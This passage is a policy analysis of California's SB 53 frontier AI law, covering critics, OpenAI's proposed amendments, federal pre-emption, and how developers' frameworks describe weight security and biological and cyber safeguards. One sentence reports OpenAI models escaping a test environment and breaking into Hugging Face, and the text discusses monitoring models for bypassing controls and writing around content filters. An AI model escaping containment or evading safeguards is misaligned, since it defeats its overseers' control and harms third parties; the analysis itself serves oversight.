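A second group of critics rejects SB 53 as a safety law because a company can comply by accurately describing poor practice. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, Americans for Responsible Innovation imagines a large developer that openly admits to doing "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. SB 53 would allow this, and it would also allow a developer to drop a serious promise by publishing a new version of its framework.

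The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, finds four things missing:

- **Verification.** SB 53 gives the state no systematic way to find out whether companies keep their commitments. Enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, so the state may act only in egregious cases.
- **Standards.** No one has to judge whether a commitment is good enough. If a developer finds that a model already on the market poses a substantial catastrophic risk, SB 53 itself does not require it to reduce that risk.
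- **Updating.** California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and could repair the law. Congress can take years over a change that everyone agrees on, so a federal copy of SB 53 might stay frozen.
- **Emergency response.** If officials learn that a catastrophe is under way or about to happen, SB 53 does not give them any special power to stop it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation call SB 53 "a good first step for transparency" but object mainly to making it the national rule. They want a federal law to include outside verification, an agency that can set binding standards and change the list of companies covered, and emergency powers for federal experts. They pointed to the original RAISE Act as a better model because it banned unreasonably risky releases, though New York has since dropped that ban. They also criticize SB 53 by quoting the California Report, which led to the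 law. The report warned, with tobacco companies in mind, that "Transparency alone is insufficient".

*California's Disclosure Gambit* makes the related objection that companies under SB 53 "articulate what they are doing" but never have to prove that it works. A model can fail its developer's own safety test and still go on sale, which SB 1047 would in some cases have prevented. The essay argues that disclosure disciplines companies only when the law also sets performance standards and provides real enforcement. It cites three precedents: financial disclosure did not prevent the 2008 crash, environmental impact statements have not stopped ecological damage, and nutrition labels have not ended obesity. A defender could answer that all three problems might have been worse without disclosure. Critics reply that a partly effective rule against mass-casualty weapons is much harder to accept than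 a partly effective nutrition label.

A companion piece, Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis*, scores SB 53 on ten principles of AI oversight using a four-level scale. The law gets a zero on two principles and no more than a 2, "partial", on the rest. On security, for example, it has developers describe their measures but does not say which attackers those measures must withstand, and it does not require red teaming, in which hired experts try to break a system's defences. Some of the low scores reflect the checklist's breadth. One of the zeros is for training data, including who owns it and where it came from, which has little to do with catastrophic risk. But SB 53 also requires no independent audit and does not bar developers from releasing a dangerous model, and both gaps bear on the law's central purpose.

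Those who want outside checks differ on who should carry them out. Encode AI promoted the July 2025 version of SB 53, which still included private audits. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that Illinois has now adopted such a duty, which advocates had failed to get into either of the earlier laws. Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, also prefers private verifiers. He rejects a government licence for each model because he thinks the risks of a general-purpose technology are too varied for any single licensing body, and he worries about giving one office so much power. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want Congress to create an expert agency to enforce rules on safety testing and transparency. They warn that the government improvises without a proper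 statute. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations.

### OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI joined those asking for more than disclosure, a month after revealing that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. In a LinkedIn post, its global affairs team called SB 53 an "important foundation" and asked California to add two duties. The first would require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for signs of a serious incident, which the post defined as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. The second would require them to strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development,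 specifically to prevent the model from bypassing the company's own controls. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the post.

Both proposals would require companies to take specific actions, whereas most of SB 53 requires them to describe what they do. The current law already requires developers to report on the risks of internal use, but a developer could truthfully report that it reviews its training runs once a month. OpenAI's amendment would require it to monitor those runs while they are in progress. As 林 points out, someone would still have to decide which signals count as a possible serious incident, who reads them and when to intervene.

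Accounts differ on how completely OpenAI reversed its position. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, also says that it opposed the law. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* instead describes a change of emphasis, because OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom never named SB 53. The letter asked him to align state rules with federal and international ones and warned about the cost of fragmented regulation. OpenAI had already been moving toward its new position for some months. By July 2026, according to 林, it was saying that state laws could form a common baseline of published frameworks, incident reports and independent audits.

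One objection is that OpenAI can afford these duties but its competitors may not be able to. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the amendments could force other developers to spend heavily on safety staff and monitoring technology, creating a regulatory "moat" around the established companies. OpenAI said that tighter security for its training and testing had taken substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In its 2025 letter to Newsom, it had warned that large firms can absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot". Tech Policy Press' *Transparency Won't Be Enough for AI Accountability* raises the same suspicion about disclosure rules in general, because large companies hire the lobbyists who help write the rules and small ones struggle to keep up with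 them.

The strength of Kimura's objection depends on which companies the amendment would cover. If California imposed the new duties only on large frontier developers, a start-up with $20 million in revenue would not have to do anything new. If it imposed them on everyone who trains a model above the computation threshold, the objection would be serious. Kimura also allowed that the safeguards may be necessary even if his objection is right.

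### Voluntary commitments or one national rule

Some opponents of the state mandates would leave safety practice mainly to the companies. Others accept binding rules but want Congress to write them.

*Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?* (Howell, 2026) urges AI leaders to look for solutions within their own industry instead of handing the problem to politicians. The reasoning behind this position predates the state laws. The R Street Institute (2023), a free-market think tank, argued that developers update some systems weekly or even daily, so policy should address how a system performs and not the process behind it. It wanted government to encourage transparency but opposed rigid mandates. On this argument, even a duty to publish may do harm if staff spend their time keeping documents in line with a statute while the product keeps changing.

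Purely voluntary promises are easy to break, but the libertarian Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that companies can be held to the promises in the voluntary accord between the White House and leading developers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, could punish a company that breaks a commitment it has announced. Companies can choose an auditor without waiting for the government to license one. If something goes wrong, the record of a company's promises and the auditor's findings would help a court tell recklessness from an honest accident. The institute admits that the accord does not explain when the government may step in, and it is unsure how long voluntary rules can last.

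Cato and supporters of SB 53 describe similar mechanisms, in which a company makes a public promise and an authority can punish it for breaking that promise. They disagree about whether the law needs to compel the promise.

Those who want a national rule worry most about cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate also covers all kinds of state AI laws. CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law. Only a few of them dealt with frontier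 models.

The three frontier laws are still nearly identical, but they have begun to diverge. Illinois will require an audit that California and New York do not, and New York's new office can make further rules. If ten more states followed, a developer might have to write up the same test in several formats and answer to regulators who disagreed about what counts as an incident. Matt Schruers, CCIA's chief executive, argued on a December 2026 panel about AI rules generally that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most and may drive some services out of a state, according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Chamber of Progress, another industry group, had asked Newsom to veto SB 53 partly because it expected California's rules to conflict with those elsewhere, 林 reports.

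States may also lack the expertise to use the disclosures they receive. Judging whether a model gives real help with a biological weapon may require classified knowledge that a state emergency office does not have. OpenAI supports state disclosure rules but argues that federal agencies should lead the evaluation of the most advanced models. Some defenders of state regulation partly agree. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, told the December panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. *AI Regulation*, a legal article from Stanford researchers, holds that disclosure works only if an agency has the skill and capacity to identify and verify the relevant information. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, doubted on the same panel whether existing federal agencies have that skill and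 capacity either.

Finally, publication can help attackers. If a framework revealed that a developer reviews only 1 percent of biology conversations, an attacker would know that theirs would probably go unreviewed. Foreign intelligence services could compare how several companies protect their model weights and target the least secure company first. SB 53 allows redactions to prevent this, but each company has to guess how an attacker could use a given fact, and it cannot withdraw a fact published by mistake. Opponents of mandates can argue that a confidential report to a competent federal agency would give the government the same information at less risk.

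### The dispute over federal pre-emption

A federal law pre-empts state laws when it displaces them. It can set a ceiling, which forbids states from going further, or a floor, which allows stricter state laws. Much of the argument in Washington is now about which one Congress should choose.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then tried to act without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it cut off some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Butler replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement suggesting that federal rules already override some state AI laws. EPIC told the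 commission that it had no authority to eliminate state laws either, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

The administration also objects to disclosure laws modeled on California's. Fiefia's bill in Utah would have required large developers, as defined by California's thresholds for computation and revenue, to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days. It would also have required child-protection plans for popular chatbots. In February 2026, the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it called "unfixable". The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). In March, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome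 national standard".

Congress has considered two main texts since then, both from Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that their draft Great American AI Act, released in June 2026, would have suspended state laws for three years. In return, the draft offered a federal version of the state duties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that it closely tracked the three state laws, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that it also provided for independent verification organisations under federal supervision. Fiefia said in December that three years is a very long time in AI. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the freeze, predicting that technology companies would use it in court against state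 measures.

The FRONTIER Act, which the two representatives introduced in July, has a narrower clause that would stop states from adding "new substantive obligations" for AI developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The clause would at least prevent California from adding an audit to SB 53 later. Trahan has since proposed to turn it into a minimum that states could exceed. Obernolte has not agreed to her changes, and she may go ahead without him, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which strengthens her position.

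A federal floor would suit Butler, who wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve any direct conflicts. Industry would get less of what it wants, because companies could still face stricter rules in some states. Schruers told the panel that the aim is a harmonised national approach, not pre-emption "for its own sake".

Under certain conditions, OpenAI and Anthropic both want a federal law to override some state rules. In June OpenAI proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write the Californian, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then pre-empt the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would require safety testing, published plans and regular reviews by registered outside evaluators. The bill would override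 some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Under the bill, the government could block a dangerous model only by persuading a federal judge. Anthropic now supports much more than the disclosure it endorsed in 2025, though some of its critics think the bill gives away too much. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that any pre-emption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like" and come only with a very strong federal standard. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that the draft's standard was not strong.

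Some supporters of a national rule fear that it will protect the largest companies. The pseudonymous newsletter writer amuseonx favours one federal rulebook in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, but notes that the FRONTIER Act would make the very largest developers hire licensed assessors. If only a few firms qualify as assessors and each review takes months, the shortage could keep new companies out.

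None of the three speakers on the December panel predicted a comprehensive federal law within a year.

### Where the views divide

All three positions rest partly on claims that the first year of SB 53 can test:

1. **How informative are the published reports?** The hope that disclosure will produce evidence for better rules depends on reports with enough detail to learn from, especially about cyberattacks and biological misuse. If developers publish mostly generalities, that hope weakens, and so does the fear that the reports will help attackers.
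2. **Can outsiders check what developers report?** Americans for Responsible Innovation want compulsory verification because they expect SB 53 to catch only flagrant breaches. Their case would be less urgent if companies already gave independent testers enough access. It also needs an answer to Schruers, who asked what an auditor would measure and against which standard.
3. **Do incident reports catch what matters?** The "feedback loop" fails if a serious event falls outside the legal definition, or if officials learn about it from the news.
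4. **Does enforcement deter?** A published promise binds a company only if breaking it is likely to cost something. This applies to SB 53 and equally to Cato's proposal, which relies on the FTC.
5. **Does the law add anything to voluntary practice?** If developers would publish the same documents and keep the same promises anyway, then even a modest compliance cost is hard to justify. Anthropic's argument for a legal minimum assumes that under competitive pressure some of them would not.

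## What published reports say about cyberattacks and biological misuse

The frameworks that the largest developers published in 2025 and 2026 describe which dangers each company tests for and what kinds of safeguards it uses. It is much harder to learn from them how well those safeguards work. To judge that, an expert would want to know which outside standard a company meets, which of its measures someone could test, what type of attacker it expects to stop, and what happened when someone tried to get past the safeguards. The companies often supply some of the first three but almost never report the results of such attempts.

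Developers don't always make clear which document is the framework that California's SB 53 requires. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May and identifies it as that framework. Anthropic announced a Frontier Compliance Framework for the same purpose in December 2025. xAI (2025), the developer of the Grok models, stated in its December framework that it complied with SB 53, but the replacement that xAI (2026) issued in June mentions the EU's Code of Practice and not SB 53. Google does not state whether its framework is its SB 53 document. SB 53 obliges a developer to keep the promises in its SB 53 framework, so a reader who can't identify that framework can't tell which promises the Attorney General could enforce.

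### RAND's security levels

Nevo and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for the US research institute RAND, set out five security levels for model weights. They define each level by the attackers it should keep out:

- **Level 1:** amateurs.
- **Level 2:** professional hackers making opportunistic attempts.
- **Level 3:** criminal syndicates and insiders.
- **Level 4:** routine operations by the most capable state hacking agencies.
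- **Level 5:** those agencies' top-priority operations.

The scale is useful because a list of measures doesn't show which attackers they would stop. Encryption may stop an amateur who copies a file, but an intelligence service might recruit the employee who holds the key.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adapts RAND's scale. For models that could give substantial help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, Google recommends "Security Level 2+", which RAND does not define. It takes RAND's level 2 as a baseline and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state. RAND addresses roughly this kind of attacker at level 3. Google says it follows the goals of RAND's levels, not the specific measures listed under each. This is reasonable, since RAND itself warned that its lists were not a compliance standard, but it means that two companies could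 both claim level 3 with quite different security measures.

Google defends the lower level for biology by arguing that the people who would gain most from a model's help have few resources, and so are unlikely to be able to steal its weights. But those people would not need to steal the weights themselves. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the possibility that criminals steal the weights and publish them, after which anyone could run the model. According to the post, level 3 is appropriate for current models, but only level 5 would provide real assurance.

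On cyberattacks, Google accepts that state agencies might want model weights. It argues that automated defence and social adaptation would limit the harm from a theft, so the innovation lost to stricter security would outweigh the benefit. It recommends security level 3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research and level 4 for models that fully automate it.

The recommended security levels are for the whole field, and Google can meet its own test in other ways. It may accept a model's risk if its security matches or exceeds what other companies apply to similar models, so if every rival had weak security, Google could pass with weak security too. It may also accept the risk if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. Google says its actual security may commonly exceed the recommended levels, but readers can't check that from the framework.

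### Security of model weights

| | Outside standard | Measures somebody could test | Attackers named | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ISO 27001 and related standards; SOC 2 Type II | Encryption, approval by several people, detailed logs, sandboxes with restricted outgoing traffic | Insiders, but no class of outsider | ISO certification, without findings |
| Google | RAND level 2 with additions, for biology and cyber | Examples only, such as background checks and simulated attacks by well-resourced groups | Insiders and well-resourced non-state groups | None |
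| xAI, June 2026 | NIST 800-171; SOC 2 Type II | Encryption, role-based access, real-time monitoring | Insiders, sophisticated non-state groups, state-sponsored groups | None |
| Meta, risk thresholds | None | "Heightened access controls" | None | None |

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* contains the most specific list of controls. The list includes ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and a SOC 2 Type II report, which records an outside auditor's view of whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. Both are ordinary business standards. They are evidence that OpenAI runs an orderly security programme, but they don't establish that it would keep out a criminal syndicate, let alone a state. OpenAI also mentions penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in, but doesn't say when they took place, who ran them or what they found.

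OpenAI's framework also shows the difference between omitting information and redacting it. OpenAI uses the same document as its full framework for California and as the "publicly available summary" of its Safety and Security Framework for Europe, so a fuller text presumably exists for the EU's AI Office. The public version has no marked redactions, so Californian readers get no notice of anything left out.

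xAI names NIST 800-171, a US government standard for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information. In December 2025, xAI claimed that its security was "sufficient to prevent" theft by "a motivated non-state actor". This was a bold claim, and xAI offered no evidence for it, but at least a reader knew what it was. The June version replaces it with a promise to maintain a "Security Goal" that identifies the attackers xAI's measures are designed to stop, including state-sponsored ones. The list of attackers is longer, but xAI no longer says that it can stop any of them.

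Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* sorts models into three risk levels: moderate or lower, high, and critical. At the high level, Meta will start "protocols for heightened access controls" and other protections for the weights. Its promise is more qualified at the critical level, where it will heighten access controls only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Meta also commits to including in each model's report an overview of how it secures the weights against outside and inside threats.

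### Safeguards against biological misuse

Most developers base their biological safeguards on a capability threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research group that tests AI models, describes how this usually works. A company evaluates whether a model is approaching a dangerous ability and, if it is, tightens both the security of the weights and the protections around the deployed model. The thresholds below show the level of ability that concerns each company.

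| | Threshold or limit | Named test or score | Misuser described | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Meaningful help in creating known threats (tier 2); novel threats or full automation (tier 3) | None | Novices with basic technical training (tier 2); experts (part of tier 3) | Left to reports on each model |
| Google | Help that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | None | People with low to medium resources | None |
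| xAI, December 2025 | Answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions | Three public biology tests; an internal set of questions | Malicious users | None |
| xAI, June 2026 | No numerical limit | None | Malicious users | None |
| Meta | Substantial contribution to any of five scenarios | None; examples of abilities such as graduate-level knowledge | Small groups with low or moderate skill; highly skilled groups | Promised for each model |

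Anthropic has used a similar threshold, which it calls CBRN-3, in its voluntary policy. A model reaches this threshold if it can "significantly assist" people with basic scientific training in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

These descriptions are similar, but they leave developers to judge how much help is "meaningful" or "significant". OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021, and Google measures it against a world without generative AI. Both baselines stay fixed, so a new model doesn't look harmless just because it adds little to the previous one. OpenAI says that, before running its evaluations, it sets the test scores that would indicate a new tier. It doesn't publish those scores in the framework, so a reader can't tell how far below the threshold a model scored.

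The December version of xAI's framework was the exception. xAI had worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to build a set of harmless and restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It would deploy a system only if the system answered fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions. xAI also named the public tests it used, including one on practical virology that dozens of specialists helped write and one in which a model must find the mistake in a laboratory protocol.

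The limit had obvious flaws. Outsiders could not see the questions, and 19 dangerous answers might be worse than 40 trivial ones. xAI did not specify whether the limit applied only to plain requests or also to "jailbreaks", which are tricks for getting past a model's refusals. Still, an outside tester with access to the questions could have determined whether xAI complied. In June, xAI removed the limit and the names of the tests, and wrote that it "may utilize public and internal benchmarks". xAI did not explain the removal in the new document. SB 53 requires a published justification for a material change, though xAI may have published one elsewhere.

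When Google decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider whether another company's public model has the same capability and weaker safeguards. If so, Google reasons that its own release adds little danger. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every developer applied it, the least careful company would set the standard for the rest. Google can describe this method in a framework, but couldn't use it to argue that a risk falls outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

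Anthropic gives a clearer account of how it limits misuse in the documents on its ASL-3 standard, the set of protections it applies around the CBRN-3 threshold. It runs classifiers that block dangerous conversations as they happen, and more powerful ones that check for jailbreaks afterwards. It exempts some users from the blocking after checking their organisation, their compliance with its policies and their information security. It also pays people who find and report ways around these safeguards. Readers can examine this account for weak points, such as the exempted users, without learning what triggers the classifiers, but it is not evidence that the safeguards work.

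### Cyberattacks

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out cyberattacks that a person closely supervises, but OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI all cover them. OpenAI includes the risk that a model lowers "the barriers to entry for malicious actors", and Google refers to models "assisting" in an attack. Meta also includes large-scale fraud if a model makes it much cheaper or quicker. The EU's Code is probably part of the reason, since its signatories have to assess cyberattacks whether or not a person is in charge. Californians therefore learn more about human-directed hacking than SB 53 guarantees, but it is unclear whether the state could enforce a company's promise about a risk outside the law's definition.

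The companies set different thresholds. OpenAI's second tier covers models that remove a bottleneck for small organisations, for instance by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Its third tier covers models that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems". An evaluator would have to decide how many systems count as "many". One of Meta's scenarios comes closer to a measurable threshold, because it concerns flaws in popular software that would take a team of human experts at least a month, on average, to find. Testing this would be expensive, but people can time human teams, and outsiders could understand the result.

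xAI's two versions contain one disclosure that is worth more than most of the tables. In December 2025, it reported that outside assessments placed its models below a human professional at realistic offensive tasks, so it relied on training them to refuse. It named Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges, as one of its tests. Six months later it wrote that frontier models could already give "meaningful uplift" in developing and carrying out attacks. It had by then added filters and monitoring to the refusals. A careful reader could learn from this that the company's view of the danger had changed, and roughly when. The reader still wouldn't know what the newer models scored.

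### Reports on individual models

Developers publish scores and test results mainly in the reports that accompany each model. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, assesses one model for malicious use and loss of control. It reports separate tests for dangerous abilities in biology and related weapons, in cyberattacks and in manipulation. The card refers to the 2025 framework, so in April a reader could compare an answer rate with a published limit. An answer rate of 4 percent would have passed then, but for a model that xAI releases under the June text, a reader would have no published limit to compare it with.

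Low failure rates are also hard to interpret without a description of the test. The Effective Altruism Forum post discusses an earlier disclosure in which xAI said that its model, even without filters, answered 0 percent of harmful requests by default and 1 percent under a jailbreak. According to the post, the model nevertheless answered direct requests about making a nerve agent. Both figures may still have been accurate for the questions xAI chose. The post also criticizes xAI for announcing "filters" without explaining what they were or how well they worked, though it acknowledges that xAI's protections might be deliberately narrow and still effective.

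A company may report that it treats a threshold as reached only because it couldn't rule the capability out. OpenAI says it has classified models this way "out of an abundance of caution", without direct evidence that they had reached the threshold. Anthropic decided to apply stronger protections to its next, most advanced model before it had determined that they were necessary, partly to get practice in running them. This is sensible, but it makes the label ambiguous. Two models at the same tier could have very different capabilities, and a journalist who reads "reached" as "proven" will overstate the evidence. A useful report would separate the measured result from the decision the company based on it.

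Meta has made the most detailed promises about what its reports will contain. Meta undertakes to publish, for each model:

- its evaluation results, with comparisons to similar models and, where available and relevant, to human experts;
- the methods, time and resources behind the tests, and the access it gave to internal and external evaluators;
- evidence of risks it observed before publication, including during internal use;
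- its reasons for believing that the safeguards are adequate.

If this is the framework that Meta publishes for SB 53, its promises are binding, and an omission from the report would be easier to prove than a breach of "robust access controls". But Meta promises full methodological detail only for open-source tests, and the most informative biological tests are often private. It says it will publish the report "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", whereas SB 53 requires publication before or at deployment. It also plans limited trials with some users before general release, which it will describe afterwards. Meta could argue that such a trial serves mainly to evaluate the model and so isn't a deployment under the statute, but that argument weakens as the trial grows.

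Reports can also go out of date. OpenAI will decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It won't consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. This saves its staff some work but leaves readers with an old assessment of a model still in use.

### What a claim of uplift can rest on

"Uplift" means how much more a person can do with a model than without it. Many tests measure something easier, such as whether the model can answer exam questions about virology. A model might answer every question correctly and still be of little use to someone with no laboratory experience. It might also do badly on the exam but help a beginner in ways the exam didn't cover.

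*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with either AI models from mid-2025 or the internet only. The participants attempted safe tasks that stood in for the stages of more dangerous work. The main outcome was the share who completed the core sequence of tasks, which was 5.2 percent (about four people) in the group with AI models and 6.6 percent (about five people) in the group without.

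The result is evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models could turn most beginners into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that the models gave no help at all. So few people in either group finished that one or two more successes could have changed which group did better. The researchers later combined the results of the separate tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI help reducing the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubling it.

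Given these results, a sceptic can argue that nobody has shown the "meaningful" help to novices described in OpenAI's second tier, at least for models of that generation. A cautious developer can reply that an interval reaching past 2.5 doesn't rule out such help, and that models have improved since. The trial also provides no evidence about skilled users, who appear in OpenAI's third tier and in Meta's scenarios. They need less help with basic technique, but a model might save them months on the hard parts.

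A report that claims or denies uplift should therefore specify who took part, what the comparison was, what participants had to do, how many succeeded and how uncertain the estimate is. A single adjective such as "limited" could describe the main outcome, the later estimate or either end of that estimate's uncertainty interval.

### How outsiders score the documents

The broadest systematic effort by researchers to measure the quality of these documents is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged about 40 points, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. The compilers revised the indicators between editions, so the fall doesn't prove that companies became that much more secretive. Many of the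 indicators concern training data, computing resources and how people use the models, so a company could gain many points without publishing anything that helps a reader judge its biology filters. IBM's lead does not mean it has the best protection against catastrophic misuse.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent, so the low scores are partly due to companies not adopting practices that a rival already uses. Nearly all of the companies failed to state in numbers how much risk they would tolerate. In their 2026 frameworks,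 OpenAI, Google and xAI all promise to keep risk "acceptable" but still do not define that as a probability.

Like any scoring of documents, the study measures what companies write, so a company could score well with an excellent plan that it ignores. The criteria also assume that AI developers should resemble nuclear plants or airlines, which some engineers would dispute because nobody has decades of accident data for AI. A low score is still informative. For example, if a framework contains no quantitative limit, outsiders can't check whether the company stays within one, however diligent the company is.

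STREAM is a more precise tool for biology. McCaslin and colleagues (2025) developed this standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Under STREAM, a developer should explain how each test relates to a real threat, how it built and graded the test, which version of the model it used, and how hard it tried to draw out the model's abilities. The developer should also report the scores, compare them with human performance, and explain how they led to its conclusion. STREAM includes a three-page template, so a company that has already run the tests should have only modest extra work.

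STREAM deals with reporting, so a developer could follow it perfectly and still run a poor test. It is useful because an expert could then see from the report that the test was poor. Meta's promised reports would include much of the same information. SB 53 does not require developers to use STREAM.

### The secrecy dilemma

Developers have reason to withhold some of this information. A description that lets a biologist judge whether a filter covers the right topics may also help a malicious biologist find what the filter misses. Meta says it withholds the detailed steps of its threat scenarios while it works out how to balance transparency and security. SB 53 permits redactions for such reasons.

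This reason for secrecy is stronger for some safeguards than for others. Cryptographers have long held that a system should remain secure even when an attacker knows everything about it except the key. Much of the security around model weights works this way. A rule that two people must approve every copy remains strong after the company announces it, and a thief who learns that the weights are on a restricted network learns mainly that they are hard to steal. However, disclosing the approvers' names or the network's layout could help a thief.

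Content filters have no secret key to protect them once their details are public. Someone who knows which phrases or topics trigger a filter can write around them, so developers have a better case for keeping those details private. xAI's December framework listed the stages of weapons work at which its models should withhold help, and a company might understandably prefer to describe those stages less fully later. That argument doesn't apply to the limit of 1 answer in 20. It is hard to see how publishing that number would have helped an attacker, and removing it made it harder for the public to hold xAI to account.

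Suppose a company published this statement: "In May, an outside laboratory with an ordinary customer's access spent 200 hours seeking prohibited biological help from our model. It succeeded on 3 of 150 tasks. We have corrected the faults and the laboratory has repeated the test." A reader would learn who did the testing, when, with what access and effort, and how often the safeguard failed. An attacker would learn that some faults had existed, but not where they were or how the company fixed them. If the company had not yet fixed them, it could delay the statement for a few weeks, as software companies commonly do with security flaws. The failure rate would add little to what attackers already know, because developers admit in their frameworks that users will attempt jailbreaks and that safeguards leave some risk. A similar statement about weight security would include the standard the company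 met, the class of attacker the testers imitated, the date, and whether the testers reached the weights.

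## Independent checks on what developers report

A company could publish all of these details and still describe its safeguards inaccurately. Readers can see whether a report is clear and whether it contradicts an earlier one, but they can't see the servers, the access logs or the tests that the company left out. In California, nobody else routinely inspects them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing in August 2026 that "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

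### Four claims about a safeguard

A developer might publish a rule that two employees must approve any copying of unreleased model weights. In doing so, it is in effect making four claims that each need different evidence: that the rule is in force, that its design is sound, that it operates consistently, and that it makes theft less likely.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Who can obtain it |
|---|---|---|
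| The safeguard exists | The live settings of the system that holds the weights; an attempt to copy them with one approval, which should fail | Staff; an auditor with access to the system |
| It is well designed | A list of every route to the weights, including backups and administrators' accounts; a description of the attackers the rule should stop | Staff; a security expert under a confidentiality agreement; the public in part, if the framework is specific |
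| It operates consistently | Complete logs covering several months, with a random sample checked against the original requests | Staff; an auditor who chooses the sample; an investigator with power to demand records |
| It reduces the risk | Serious attempts by skilled testers to steal the weights while the rule is in force | Testers whom the company allows to attack its systems |

In their frameworks, developers mostly make the first claim and offer some support for the second. The other two depend on records and experiments that companies have little reason to share.

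Outsiders can check a biology filter more thoroughly, because any customer can send it requests. A researcher with an ordinary account can confirm that the filter exists and look for ways around it, but can't find out how many users the company exempts or whether the filter stopped working for a week. Showing that the filter reduces the risk is harder still. It might block 99 percent of dangerous requests and still make little difference if the answers it lets through contain what a weapon-maker needs.

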